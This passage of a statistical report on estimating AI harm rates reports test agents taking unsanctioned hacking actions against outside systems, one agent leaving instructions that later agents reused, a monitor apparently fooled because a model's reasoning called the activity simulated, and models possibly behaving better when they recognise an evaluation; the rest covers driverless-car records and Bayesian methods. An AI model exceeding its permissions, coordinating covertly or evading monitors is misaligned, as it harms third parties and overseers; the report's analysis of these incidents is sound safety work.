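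Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% interval of 4.3% to 14%. That is about 1,800 times Anthropic's rate of 4.6 affected runs per 100,000, but the tests differed in several ways. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. Some of its prompts were misconfigured, which misled the agent into treating the task as unsolvable within its scope. AISI also counted attempts, whereas Anthropic counted only runs in which a model got into somebody's systems.

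The average of 8.2% also hides large differences between models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.3% to 13% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | below 6.6% (one-sided) |

The Mythos 5 runs affected one another, so the model's apparent tendency towards this behaviour, about seven times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, may be overstated. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI warns that the 19 actions "were not separate incidents" and traces most of them to one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent.

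In the extreme case where all nine Mythos 5 runs with incidents were one linked event, Mythos 5 would have one event in 35 separate units (34 clean runs and one cluster), the same record as GPT-5.6 Sol. That assumption is probably too strong, because AISI also mentions a handful of related actions elsewhere, and Anthropic's simulations independently suggest that Mythos 5 is unusually prone to such actions. Still, the 122 runs are much weaker evidence of a difference between the two models than they appear to be in the table.

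People also know about these 122 runs because something went wrong in them. AISI has run many other evaluations and is now auditing them for similar behaviour. If it finds none, the rate across all its testing will be far below 8%. Counting only the tests that made the news would overstate the rate, just as studying only the aircraft types that had crashed would overstate the rate of crashes.

After the summer's disclosures, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, made an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties (METR, 2026). That is reassuring, but a count of zero gives an upper bound on the rate only if we know how many runs the scan covered and how many of those had internet access.

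METR may also supply some of the missing denominators for Anthropic. It has agreed with the company to investigate the four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. METR will be able to question employees and examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. No findings from the investigation appear to have come out by early November 2026, but METR did publish two other assessments of Anthropic in that time. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on an internal company document from August. The other assessment, on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, is separate from the hacking investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed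 up its own development?* Neither is independent confirmation of the four incidents.

### From test rates to rates in use

Customers use these models with safeguards that the evaluators had removed, and mostly for tasks that don't involve attacking anything. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and AISI sees no clear indication of it outside testing. To get a rate for models in use, the earlier formula needs one more factor:

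P(harm in a run) = P(the situation arises) × P(harmful action in that situation) × P(the safeguards miss it)

The simulations estimate only the middle factor. Anthropic has some evidence on the last factor because it ran its safeguards over the transcripts of the first three incidents. The filters for Claude Fable 5, one of its released models, would have blocked all three. A separate filter for its coding product would have stopped two but blocked only 7% of the research model's actions. A monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would also have caught two. It would probably have missed Mythos 5, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the activity as simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the model's actions instead of 1%.

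The filters blocked all three incidents, but three is a very small sample. At 95% confidence, that count alone is compatible with filters that miss up to 63% of such incidents. Anthropic has stronger evidence than the count, because the filters flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, and a single flag is enough to end a session. But the filters detect cyberattacks, and in Anthropic's simulations Mythos 5 also pushed past boundaries in general software work.

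Nobody has measured how often the dangerous situation arises in use. If it occurs between once in ten million runs and once in ten thousand, and the safeguards miss between 1% and 63% of harmful actions, the rate could be anywhere from about 0.08 to 5,200 per 100 million runs, even with the middle factor fixed at 82%.

The error could go in either direction. Switching off safeguards and setting near-impossible tasks raises test rates. But Anthropic warns that models may recognise an evaluation and behave better during it, and that no set of tests covers everything users will ask for.

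Comparisons between models carry over to real use somewhat better than absolute rates do. If Mythos 5.1 replaced Mythos 5 and the other two factors stayed the same, the fall from 82% to 33% would cut the rate in real use by 60%, whatever that rate had been. This holds only if the simulation ranks the models correctly, and Anthropic has reservations about how precisely it does, and if people use the new model as they used the old one. If they gave it three times as many long, unsupervised tasks, the expected number of incidents would rise by about a fifth.

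## Counts from AI systems in use

Test runs cannot show how often AI causes harm in ordinary use, so analysts also need records of systems the public already uses. The best records of this kind are for driverless cars, because operators count miles as well as crashes. For chatbots and AI agents, there are long lists of incidents but no agreed measure of use.

### Driverless miles

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the cars would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles,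 or 400 years for the same fleet.

Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by then. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has since come close to the 275 million miles, but while running a taxi service rather than in tests before launch. Waymo's *Safety Impact* reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American cities up to June 2026.

We can test how much this record should move a sceptic who expects driverless cars to crash as often as human drivers. Let E be the number of crashes that human drivers would have had over the same distance, and k the number Waymo had. If the sceptic has a gamma prior with shape a and a mean equal to the human rate, the posterior mean, as a share of the human rate, is

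(a + k)/(a + E)

The table gives this share for three priors. The first three rows use crash counts calculated from Waymo's published differences, and the last two use the national death rate.

| Outcome | Human drivers (E) | Waymo (k) | a = 0.5 | a = 10 | a = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 18% | 19% | 25% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 18% | 20% | 34% |
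| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 6% | 19% | 65% |
| Death, if Waymo had none | 3 | 0 | 14% | 77% | 97% |
| Death, if Waymo had three | 3 | 3 | 101% | 100% | 100% |

Even the sceptic with a = 100, who starts out 95% sure that the driverless rate is within about 20% of the human one, ends up estimating the injury rate at a quarter of the human rate, so the injury data now outweigh any reasonable prior. For serious injuries, all three sceptics conclude that Waymo's cars do better than human drivers, but they disagree widely about how much better.

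For deaths, the prior still affects the estimate more than the record does. Waymo does not publish a separate count of deaths because it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. Its serious-injury category includes deaths, so at most three of the crashes in that category were fatal. The category may be incomplete, since Waymo lists a crash as "unknown" if it cannot get the police report. With a = 0.5, a single death would triple the estimate, from 14% of the human rate to 43%. The national death rate is only a rough benchmark, since it includes freeways and motorcycles and counts people rather than crashes.

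Waymo's method counts crashes regardless of fault, so a death can also enter the count when the driverless car was not to blame. In August 2026 a man died in Dallas after a car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo's figures cover five cities, and Dallas is not one of them, but the same kind of crash in those cities would count.

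### How far to trust the driverless record

Waymo supplies the figures and benefits from them, but outsiders can check them. Operators must report crashes to the US road safety regulator, and Waymo publishes its mileage and the identifier of each crash it counts. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two peer-reviewed studies of Waymo's cars. One found that over 7.1 million miles the cars had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The other covered 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

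Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer insurance claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than human drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The reinsurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo, so the evidence is not fully independent.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The review also describes an October 2025 crash that Waymo's comparison would leave out. A Waymo strayed onto a freeway it was not qualified to use and stopped in the right-hand lane. A driver steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

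Waymo's comparison excludes freeways and crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. The second exclusion is reasonable because police records of human crashes also leave out untouched vehicles, but it means the comparison misses some of the harm a badly placed car can cause.

The record also covers a limited range of conditions. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, and Waymo says its current cities get no appreciable snow. The 271 million miles also provide little evidence about the risk that a faulty software update or a cyberattack makes thousands of cars fail on the same day. The relevant exposure for that risk is the number of updates or the years of operation, and both are small.

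### Testing the parts instead

Carmakers can reduce the test driving they need by testing a car's components separately. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (2025), Werling, Faller and colleagues describe how BMW did this for a system that drives in motorway traffic jams. They use the term "Approval Trap" for building a car first and then trying to prove its safety by driving it.

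In a simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. Over 1,000 encounters, the first sensor misses no pedestrians, the second misses one and the third misses two. With a uniform prior for each sensor's failure rate, the expected rates are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 in 100,000. Reaching that figure by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 successful stops, a hundred times as many encounters.

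The saving depends on failures being independent, which they were not in Knight and Leveson's software experiment. Werling and colleagues assume independence in this example because a camera, a radar and a laser scanner work in different ways. But if one encounter in 10,000 happened in conditions that blind all three, the true chance of failure would be about 11 in 100,000, ten times the estimate.

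### Incidents without a denominator

General-purpose AI has no measure of use comparable to Waymo's mileage. The AI Incident Database, a public collection based on news reports and voluntary submissions, lists 233 incidents for 2024. Whether that number is alarming or reassuring depends on how often people used AI that year and how many incidents never reached the news.

Even for driverless cars, the database's incidents are hard to turn into a rate. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divided them by the miles that companies reported in California between December 2020 and November 2024. It found 1.67 incidents per million miles, which implies about 39 incidents over 23.4 million miles. But the incidents came from several places and the miles only from California, so the rate is too high. The database also includes near misses and software faults that no human driver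 would report to the police.

The paper compares its rate with about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers, though it urges caution. The units are also a problem, because the human figure counts crashes, while an incident rate for driverless cars resembles a rate per driver. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash in 100 miles. Waymo puts the national figures at 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

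The raw number of driverless-car incidents rose very slightly over time, but the number per mile fell. Neither change was statistically significant.

### An index of incidents per use

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (July 2026), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues tried to find out whether general-purpose AI is becoming safer per use. They built one index for incidents and another for usage, set both to 1 in 2023, and compared how fast they grew. They could not calculate an actual rate because the available data measure different things.

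The incident index averages four series:

- incidents involving generative or advanced AI in the AI Incident Database
- OpenAI's figures for content moderation, user notices and reports of child abuse material
- Anthropic's figures for banned accounts and reports of child abuse material
- lawsuits over generative or advanced AI, of which there were 173 in the three years.

The usage index averages the number of people using ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, the number of ChatGPT messages, the amount of text models process, and business spending on access to models. Business spending counts double because the other series mostly reflect consumer use.

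To test the result, Trout and colleagues recalculated it after leaving out each series in turn.

| | 2025 value, with 2023 = 1 | Range with one series left out |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 3.77 | 2.54 to 5.94 |
| Usage | 19.26 | 15.13 to 33.58 |
| Incidents ÷ usage | 0.196 | 0.112 to 0.309 |

Incidents per use fell by just over 80%, and by at least 69% with any one series left out. With two series left out at a time, the ratio fell in 35 of 36 cases. It rose sharply in the other case, which excluded both the incident database and the lawsuits and left only the companies' own figures, though the paper attributes this rise partly to missing data for 2023.

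This test shows that no single series produced the fall, but it cannot detect a bias that several series share, such as people becoming less likely to report familiar kinds of failure. Some usage measures may also grow faster than the opportunities for harm. Newer models process far more text to answer one question, and Google's total includes AI that runs automatically with ordinary searches.

The only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages 5.8-fold, so moderation per message fell by about 12%. Better detection may have hidden a larger improvement by catching more violations.

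Many of the people behind the index have a commercial interest in the subject. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did the analysis, and his co-authors include employees of the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper argues that insurers could offer billions of dollars of cover for AI agents by 2030, which would benefit several of these firms. But it also acknowledges that three yearly values cannot establish a statistical trend, and that the ratio does not measure the absolute level of risk or the size of the worst losses.

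The yearly rate of incidents is the rate per use multiplied by the amount of use, so it also need not fall when the rate per use does. The rate per use fell to 0.196 of its 2023 level while usage rose 19.26-fold, so the yearly number of incidents on the index rose 3.77-fold. The rate per use would have had to fall by 95% to keep the yearly number steady. An insurer that charges by the message might reasonably cut its price, even though a government worried about the coming year would see nearly four times as many incidents.

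### Events that nobody reports

Every count so far includes only the events that somebody recorded. Suppose each event has a chance q of being recorded, independently of the others. If events happen at rate λ, recorded events happen at rate qλ, and the chance of recording none in exposure T is

exp(−qλT)

This is the chance of no events in a fully observed period of length qT. The analyst can therefore use the ordinary gamma update with qT, the effective exposure, in place of T:

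gamma(a, b) with k recorded events becomes gamma(a + k, b + qT)

If q is 0.2, ten years without a recorded event count as only two fully observed years. For the person with a = 0.1 and b = 10 years, ten years without a recorded event would lower the estimate from 1% a year to 0.5% under full reporting, but only to 0.83% with q = 0.2. One recorded event in those ten years would raise it to 5.5% under full reporting and to 9.2% with q = 0.2, because other events may have gone unrecorded.

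However, q is usually unknown and cannot be estimated from counts alone. Ten recorded incidents a year could mean 10 real incidents that were all recorded, 20 of which half were recorded, or 100 of which a tenth were recorded. In all three cases qλ = 10, so the predicted counts are the same. Another decade of counts would give a more precise estimate of qλ but would not help separate q from λ.

The fall in Trout and colleagues' index has the same ambiguity. If true incidents per use had stayed constant while the share reported fell from 50% to 10%, recorded incidents per use would also have fallen by 80%. Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting to the AI Incident Database is growing as AI failures become less newsworthy. Businesses also have reason to keep quiet about failures that could damage their reputation.

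An absence of reported incidents can be evidence of bad reporting. Suppose an analyst knows that one serious incident happens per year on average, but thinks the reporting system is equally likely to catch 10% or 90% of incidents. The chance of three years without a report is 74% if the system catches 10%, and 7% if it catches 90%. After three such years, the analyst should be 92% sure that the system catches only 10% of incidents, and should not conclude that AI has become safer.

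Separating q from λ requires a second source of information. For human drivers, researchers used insurance data and a telephone survey to estimate that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. Waymo raises its human benchmark to allow for this. Without the adjustment, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

For AI, an analyst could compare two incident lists. Suppose one list has 60 incidents, another has 40, and 12 are on both. The first list includes 12 of the second's 40, or 30%. If the lists are independent, the first also includes about 30% of all incidents, so the true total is about 60/0.3 = 200. But two lists that rely on the news will tend to contain the same incidents, which makes q, the share of incidents a list includes, look too high and the total too low. A company's private logs would be a better check on public reports. Even these need careful searching,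 since Anthropic's first scan missed one of its four severe incidents.

### What a reporting duty does to the count

A new legal duty to report incidents can raise the count without any change in the hazard. Suppose 50 incidents happen each year, and a new law raises the share reported from 20% to 60%. The yearly count rises from 10 to 30, and an analyst who overlooks the law will think the hazard has tripled.

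The analyst can avoid this by giving each period its own q. Three years before the law and one year after it produce 60 reports in all. The effective exposure is 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.6 = 1.2 years, and dividing 60 by 1.2 gives the correct rate of 50 a year. The analyst needs an estimate of q for each period and might get these by auditing a few companies closely.

Strict reporting rules also add many trivial events to the counts. Driverless-car operators must report any contact that allegedly causes damage, while 60% of human drivers' property-damage crashes are never reported to the police. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, every vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile an hour. Waymo therefore bases its main comparisons on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags instead of on all crashes.

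Few reporting duties for advanced AI have produced usable counts so far. California's reporting duty already applies, but the first totals are not due until 2027. New York's RAISE Act, which sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but those reports go to regulators rather than the public.

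Figures on online content have been published under a different EU law, the Digital Services Act, and Trout and colleagues' index includes some of them. A single company decision can easily distort these counts. In 2024, OpenAI dropped a feature that made shared chats discoverable and removed the existing links in bulk. The removals made up more than 80% of the moderation actions that OpenAI took on its own initiative that year. Trout and colleagues excluded them because they would have dominated the 2024 figure.

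California's first incident totals will come from mandatory reports under a legal definition, so an analyst cannot treat the difference between them and earlier counts from news stories as a trend. Comparing the second year's totals with the first year's will be fairer, if the definition stays the same and companies do not become much better at finding incidents.

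## When the hazard changes from year to year

Even a complete count of AI incidents describes only the systems in use at the time. Next year's systems may be more dangerous or less. More capable models can do more damage, and people are running more agents and leaving them unsupervised for longer. But developers also add safeguards and repair faults after incidents. Jackson and colleagues point out that attackers and defenders both change their methods from month to month, while most AI risk models describe a single attack on a fixed defence. They doubt that such a model can cover even one year.

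Some dangers also begin abruptly. Carpenter and colleagues therefore give each kind of catastrophe its own starting date and count exposure only from then. If AI systems first became able to carry out a certain attack six months ago, the years before that provide no evidence of how often it will happen. By the rule of three, six months without such an attack give a 95% upper bound of six a year on its rate.

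### A rate that doubles every year

Suppose the catastrophe rate doubles every year, and call next year's rate λ. The expected number of catastrophes was λ/2 in the year just ended, λ/4 in the year before and λ/8 in the year before that. The three years together carried

λ/2 + λ/4 + λ/8 = 0.875λ

so they amount to less than one year of exposure at next year's rate. Going further back adds λ/16, λ/32 and so on, but the total never exceeds λ. However long the event-free record, the rule of three could not put next year's rate below three catastrophes.

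If the rate grows by a factor g each year, the whole past contains as much exposure as 1/(g − 1) years at next year's rate. That is ten years for growth of 10% a year, two years for 50%, and six months if the rate triples each year. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) gives 149 documented AI incidents for 2023, 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025, which is growth of about 55% a year. If catastrophes grew at the same rate, the whole past would contain as much exposure as about 1.8 years at next year's rate. The paper describes these counts as severe underestimates, but under-reporting distorts the growth rate only if the share of incidents reported has changed.

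A falling rate has the opposite effect. If the rate halves every year, the expected number of catastrophes over the last three years was 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 times next year's, compared with 3 times if the rate were constant. Three years without a catastrophe are therefore stronger evidence that next year's rate is low.

The gamma update still works if the analyst weights each past year by its hazard rate relative to next year's. With a gamma(1, 100) prior for next year's rate, three years without a catastrophe lower the mean from 1% to 0.99% if the rate has been doubling each year, to 0.97% if it has been constant, and to 0.88% if it has been halving each year.

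These differences are small compared with the growth itself. Suppose the 1% prior had described the first of the three years instead of the coming one. Annual doubling would raise the estimate to 8% by the fourth year, and three years without an incident would lower that only to 7.5%. Someone who updated correctly would therefore raise their estimate more than sevenfold without seeing a single incident.

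An old catastrophe counts as much as a recent one, unlike a quiet year, which counts for less the older it is. If a catastrophe had happened in any of the three years, the estimate for next year would be 2/100.875, or 2.0%. A catastrophe at a time when the rate was supposedly low is good evidence that the rate was higher than assumed.

### Giving old data less weight

That calculation requires the analyst to know how fast the rate is growing. Someone who knows only that old systems differ from new ones can use a *power prior*, which Ibrahim and Chen proposed in 2000, according to *From priors to performance* (2026). The analyst raises the likelihood of the old data to a power w between 0 and 1, then multiplies it by the original prior:

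Prior: λᵃ⁻¹ × exp(−bλ)

Old data, k events in exposure T: λᵏ × exp(−Tλ)

Old data raised to the power w: λʷᵏ × exp(−wTλ)

Result: gamma(a + wk, b + wT)

With w = 1 this is the ordinary update, and with w = 0 the analyst ignores the old data. The prior keeps its full weight throughout.

Medical statisticians use the method when an earlier trial is similar but not identical to the current one. *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* works through an example in which a drug trial in children borrows information from a trial in adults. An AI evaluator could treat an old model's test runs the same way. Suppose the old model completed 10,000 runs and its successor has completed 500, all without a failure. At a weight of 0.1, the old runs count as 1,000, so the evaluator has 1,500 effective runs. With a beta(½, ½) prior, the expected failure rate is 0.033%. It would be 0.10%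 if the evaluator ignored the old runs and 0.005% if the evaluator counted them fully.

Each old data set can have its own weight, an option built into the statistical software that *hdbayes* (2025) describes. An analyst might give the year just ended full weight, the year before it a half, the one before that a quarter, and so on. The effective exposure is then

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …

which never exceeds two years. A gamma(1, 100) prior can therefore never fall below 1/102, or 0.98% a year, even after a century without a catastrophe.

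The power prior also discounts old events. A catastrophe in the latest of three years would raise the estimate to 2.0%, but one in the earliest would raise it only to 1.2%. The discount is reasonable if the old rate could have been either higher or lower than today's but, for the reason given above, it is a mistake if the analyst believes the old rate was lower.

Halving the weight of old data each year is harsh by the standards of other fields. *Dynamic generalized linear models for non-Gaussian time series forecasting* (2008) uses this discount to forecast yearly immigration to the United States from 1820 to 1960, and describes it as low but suitable for capturing the peaks. But a limit on effective exposure has some theoretical support. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) derives the best weight for a given difference between the old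 and new data. With that weight, unless the two match exactly, the effective size of the old record approaches a fixed limit as the record grows.

Using that result requires knowing how different the old and new rates are. Analysts sometimes try to learn the weight on old data from the data instead, but *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) shows that this can lead them to ignore the old data completely but never to give it full weight. For AI catastrophes, the data provide almost no information about the weight, because three quiet years followed by a fourth are almost equally likely whether the rate stayed at 0.1% or rose to 1%. The analyst has to choose the weight by judgement and report how the estimate changes under other choices.

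### Letting the prior fade as well

*Time series models for count or qualitative observations* (Harvey and Fernandes, 1989) introduced a method that discounts the prior along with the old data. *A simple Bayesian state-space model for the collective risk model* (Ahn, Jeong and Lu, 2021) sets out the steps. The analyst starts each year with the previous year's posterior, gamma(a, b), and a discount q between 0 and 1.

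Before the new year's data: gamma(qa, qb)

After k events in exposure T: gamma(qa + k, qb + T)

The first step leaves the mean at a/b but multiplies the variance by 1/q, because the rate may have changed since last year. The second step is the usual update. The table compares the results for a gamma(1, 100) prior, with both discounts set to one half per year.

| Record | Constant rate | Power prior | Harvey and Fernandes |
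|---|---|---|---|
| Three quiet years | 0.97% | 0.98% | 0.88% |
| Ten quiet years | 0.91% | 0.98% | 0.047% |
| Twenty quiet years | 0.83% | 0.98% | 0.00005% |
| Ten quiet years, then one with a catastrophe | 1.8% | 2.0% | 49% |

With the Harvey and Fernandes filter, the estimate drifts towards zero as long as no catastrophe occurs. After ten years without one, the original prior has less than 5% of the weight, and the rest comes from an effective record of about two years with no events. One catastrophe then raises the estimate about a thousandfold, because one event in two years is a rate of 50% a year. Giving little weight to older data had a similar effect on the estimates after Fukushima.

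*A Classification of Observation-Driven State-Space Count Models for Panel Data* (Ahn, Jeong and colleagues, 2023) identifies a related problem, which is that the filter implies that the variance of the true rate grows without limit if yearly exposure stays within a fixed range. In the paper's extended version, the estimate can also move part of the way back to the prior mean each year. If it moves back by a fifth in the example above, a long quiet period lowers it to a floor of about 0.17% a year. That seems more sensible than a floor of zero, but a catastrophe would still raise the estimate to about 50%, because the effective record is only two years long.

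The filter works well when new events keep arriving to replace the old information. Car insurers, for example, see many claims and have good reason to think that a driver's recent claims predict more than old ones. The filter might also suit monthly counts of AI agents exceeding their permissions. For catastrophes, the power prior is the better choice, because almost all the information is in the prior and a few years without an event are a poor reason to discard it.

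However, the power prior can give an old belief too much influence for too long. After fifty years without an incident, the estimate would still be 0.98% because of the original prior. The remedy is to replace the prior when there is new evidence about AI systems, instead of letting it fade automatically. The experts whom Jackson and colleagues consulted generally thought that substantive changes, such as the release of a much more capable model or a new kind of attack, should trigger updates, and they did not want to rely on the calendar alone.

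The discount can also vary with such changes. *Scalable Bayesian modeling, monitoring and analysis of dynamic network flow data* (2016) notes that analysts sometimes discount past data more heavily when they expect a large change. An AI analyst might use a weight of 0.9 for each ordinary year and 0.3 at a major release. Three quiet years would then count as 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 years just before the release and 0.3 × 2.71 ≈ 0.81 years just after it.

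### Tying the rate to something measurable

Discounting makes an estimate less certain, but it cannot show that the hazard is rising. To forecast a rise, the analyst can tie the rate to a *covariate*, a measured quantity that should move with it, such as a model's score on a capability index. A common form is

λ = exp(c + dx)

where x is the covariate, c sets the overall level and d sets how strongly the rate responds. If d is 0.69, each extra point on the index doubles the rate. For usage, the analyst might simply assume that the rate is proportional to the number of runs.

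A covariate also affects how we should interpret the past record. Ahn, Jeong and colleagues explain that if two drivers have the same claims history and face the same risks today, the one who faced greater risks in the past should pay a lower premium, because that driver probably took more care. Likewise, a year without incidents is better evidence of safety if people ran a million AI agents that year than if they ran a thousand.

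Estimating d is difficult. Suppose x rises by one point a year for five years. By a standard approximation, an analyst would need roughly 14 events to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate that doubles every year from a constant one, and about 120 to detect growth of 20% a year. At a rate of 1% a year, the expected number of catastrophes in five years is 0.05.

A record with no events can even slightly favour an alarming trend. One analyst might believe the catastrophe rate is constant at 1% a year, while another believes it was 0.01% three years ago, then 0.1%, then 1%, and will be 10% next year. Three years without a catastrophe had a 97.0% chance under the first belief and a 98.9% chance under the second. The second fits better because it puts nearly all the danger in the future, so the record isn't evidence against it. Any confidence about how the rate is changing has to come from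 other evidence, such as more frequent kinds of incident or studies of what the systems can do.

AI researchers have only begun to build such models. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as nascent, with existing work mostly about recurring patterns and causes. One of the more ambitious attempts is *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, whose demonstration model draws on a database of 1,200 incidents. It divides incident counts by measures of exposure and estimates how late reports arrive, so that a recent month doesn't look safe because reports are still coming in. It also uses Google search trends as a covariate to separate a real rise in risk from a burst of public attention. These methods could help with common harms, but the data contain no catastrophes from which to estimate how their rate changes with capability.

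Other models assume how various factors affect the hazard. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates a market in which each AI provider starts with a 20% chance of an incident per round. Four factors then change that chance, including how much of its portfolio the provider devotes to safety. Such a simulation can show what follows from its assumptions, but it is not evidence that they are right.

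Usage is the easiest covariate to measure, but a poor one by itself. In the index by Trout and colleagues, usage rose substantially faster than incidents. Adding capability, autonomy and safeguards would make the model more realistic, but each needs its own coefficient. Jackson and colleagues accept that modellers could include changes over time this way, but warn that doing so would greatly increase the number of parameters and the uncertainty.

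### When somebody has repaired the cause

After a catastrophe, the developer will probably find the cause, fix it and argue that the event should no longer count in the record. If the fault is gone, the same accident cannot happen again, and counting it would overstate the danger of the repaired system.

This argument is sound if the possible causes of catastrophe are unrelated. An accident caused by one fault is then no evidence about the others, and repairing that fault removes all the risk the accident revealed. But faults often have a common origin, such as hurried testing or a careless supplier. The accident is then also evidence of how often such faults arise and how often people miss them.

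To put numbers on the reply, suppose that one unknown factor, such as the quality of testing, raises or lowers the danger from every cause together. Suppose also that the repaired cause made up a share s of the total hazard. After one catastrophe in exposure T, the expected rate from the remaining causes is

(1 − s) × (a + 1)/(b + T)

The table gives the results for one catastrophe in three years, using priors that all start at 1% a year.

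| Shape a | No repair | Repaired cause was 10% of the hazard | Repaired cause was 50% of the hazard | Event discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.5% | 7.6% | 4.2% | 0.77% |
| 1 | 1.9% | 1.7% | 0.97% | 0.97% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 0.99% | 0.55% | 1.00% |

Discarding the event gives the same answer as this formula when s = 1/(a + 1). The repaired cause must then have made up half of the hazard for the person with a = 1, and 91% of it for the person with a = 0.1. So the more unsure people were about AI before a catastrophe, the stronger their reasons for discarding it afterwards need to be.

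Always discarding repaired events also produces absurd results. Suppose three catastrophes happen in ten years and developers repair the cause each time. With a gamma(1, 100) prior, an analyst who discards all three estimates 0.91% a year, the same as after ten years without a catastrophe. Keeping them gives 3.6%. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues warn that the failure-free records of redesigned robots make the usual Bayesian estimates far too optimistic.

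An analyst who accepts that the repair created a new system should discard the quiet years before the catastrophe as well as the catastrophe itself, because both belonged to the old system. The estimate then returns to the prior of 1%. A compromise is to keep the quiet years and the catastrophe but give the catastrophe less weight, as in a power prior. At half weight, one catastrophe in three years gives 1.5/103, or 1.5% a year.

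A catastrophe can also raise the hazard for a while, even if the repair works. Carpenter and colleagues expect attacks to come in clusters after somebody discovers a new exploit or AI reaches a new capability level, and a repair to one company's model will not protect the others. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* makes a similar assumption about individual providers. Each major or critical incident adds 0.02 to a provider's risk, up to a limit of 0.10, and stops counting after 15 rounds, by which time the provider's safety culture is assumed to have recovered.

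Investigators can check whether incidents share a cause. Anthropic's four break-ins all happened in one supplier's environments, and closing off the internet there removes the immediate cause. But the first break-in happened in January, and Anthropic did not start searching for such cases until July. An analyst should still give those four events some weight, because if one mistake went unnoticed for six months, similar ones could be present elsewhere.

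## From incidents short of catastrophe to a catastrophe rate

Almost all the AI events in the public record, including Anthropic's four break-ins, stopped well short of catastrophe. It isn't obvious whether they should make people more worried about a catastrophe or less. They show that things go wrong, but also that the damage stayed small when they did. An analyst can keep these two lessons apart by splitting the rate in two:

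catastrophe rate = incident rate × chance that an incident becomes catastrophic

If there are two incidents a year and one in 200 becomes a catastrophe, the catastrophe rate is 1% a year.

### Updating both parts

Incidents, including catastrophes, occur at rate r, and an incident becomes catastrophic with probability p. The analyst gives r a gamma(a, b) prior and p an independent beta(α, β) prior.

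Suppose k incidents happen in exposure T and none becomes catastrophic. The likelihood is the chance of k incidents multiplied by the chance that all k stop short:

[(rT)ᵏ × exp(−rT) / k!] × (1 − p)ᵏ

The part in square brackets contains only r and the rest contains only p, so the analyst can update the two priors separately:

gamma(a, b) becomes gamma(a + k, b + T)

beta(α, β) becomes beta(α, β + k)

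Since r and p are still independent, the mean of their product is the product of their means:

estimated catastrophe rate = (a + k)/(b + T) × α/(α + β + k)

Each harmless incident raises the first fraction and lowers the second. To see which effect is larger, compare the estimate just before an incident with the estimate just after it. The incident multiplies the first fraction by (a + k + 1)/(a + k) and the second by (α + β + k)/(α + β + k + 1). The estimate therefore rises if

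(a + k + 1)(α + β + k) > (a + k)(α + β + k + 1)

Multiplying out and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves α + β + k > a + k, or

α + β > a

The result does not depend on the number of earlier incidents, k, or on b or T. Someone whose estimate rises after the first harmless incident will therefore also raise it after the hundredth, though by much less. For a given exposure, even an unlimited number of harmless incidents can change the estimate only by a factor of (α + β)/a.

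### Four harmless incidents in a year

Suppose three people each expect one incident a year, with a = b = 1, and each give an incident a 1% chance of becoming catastrophic. They all start with an estimated catastrophe rate of 1% a year, but their values of α + β are 50, 1 and 0.5. The table shows their estimates after one year.

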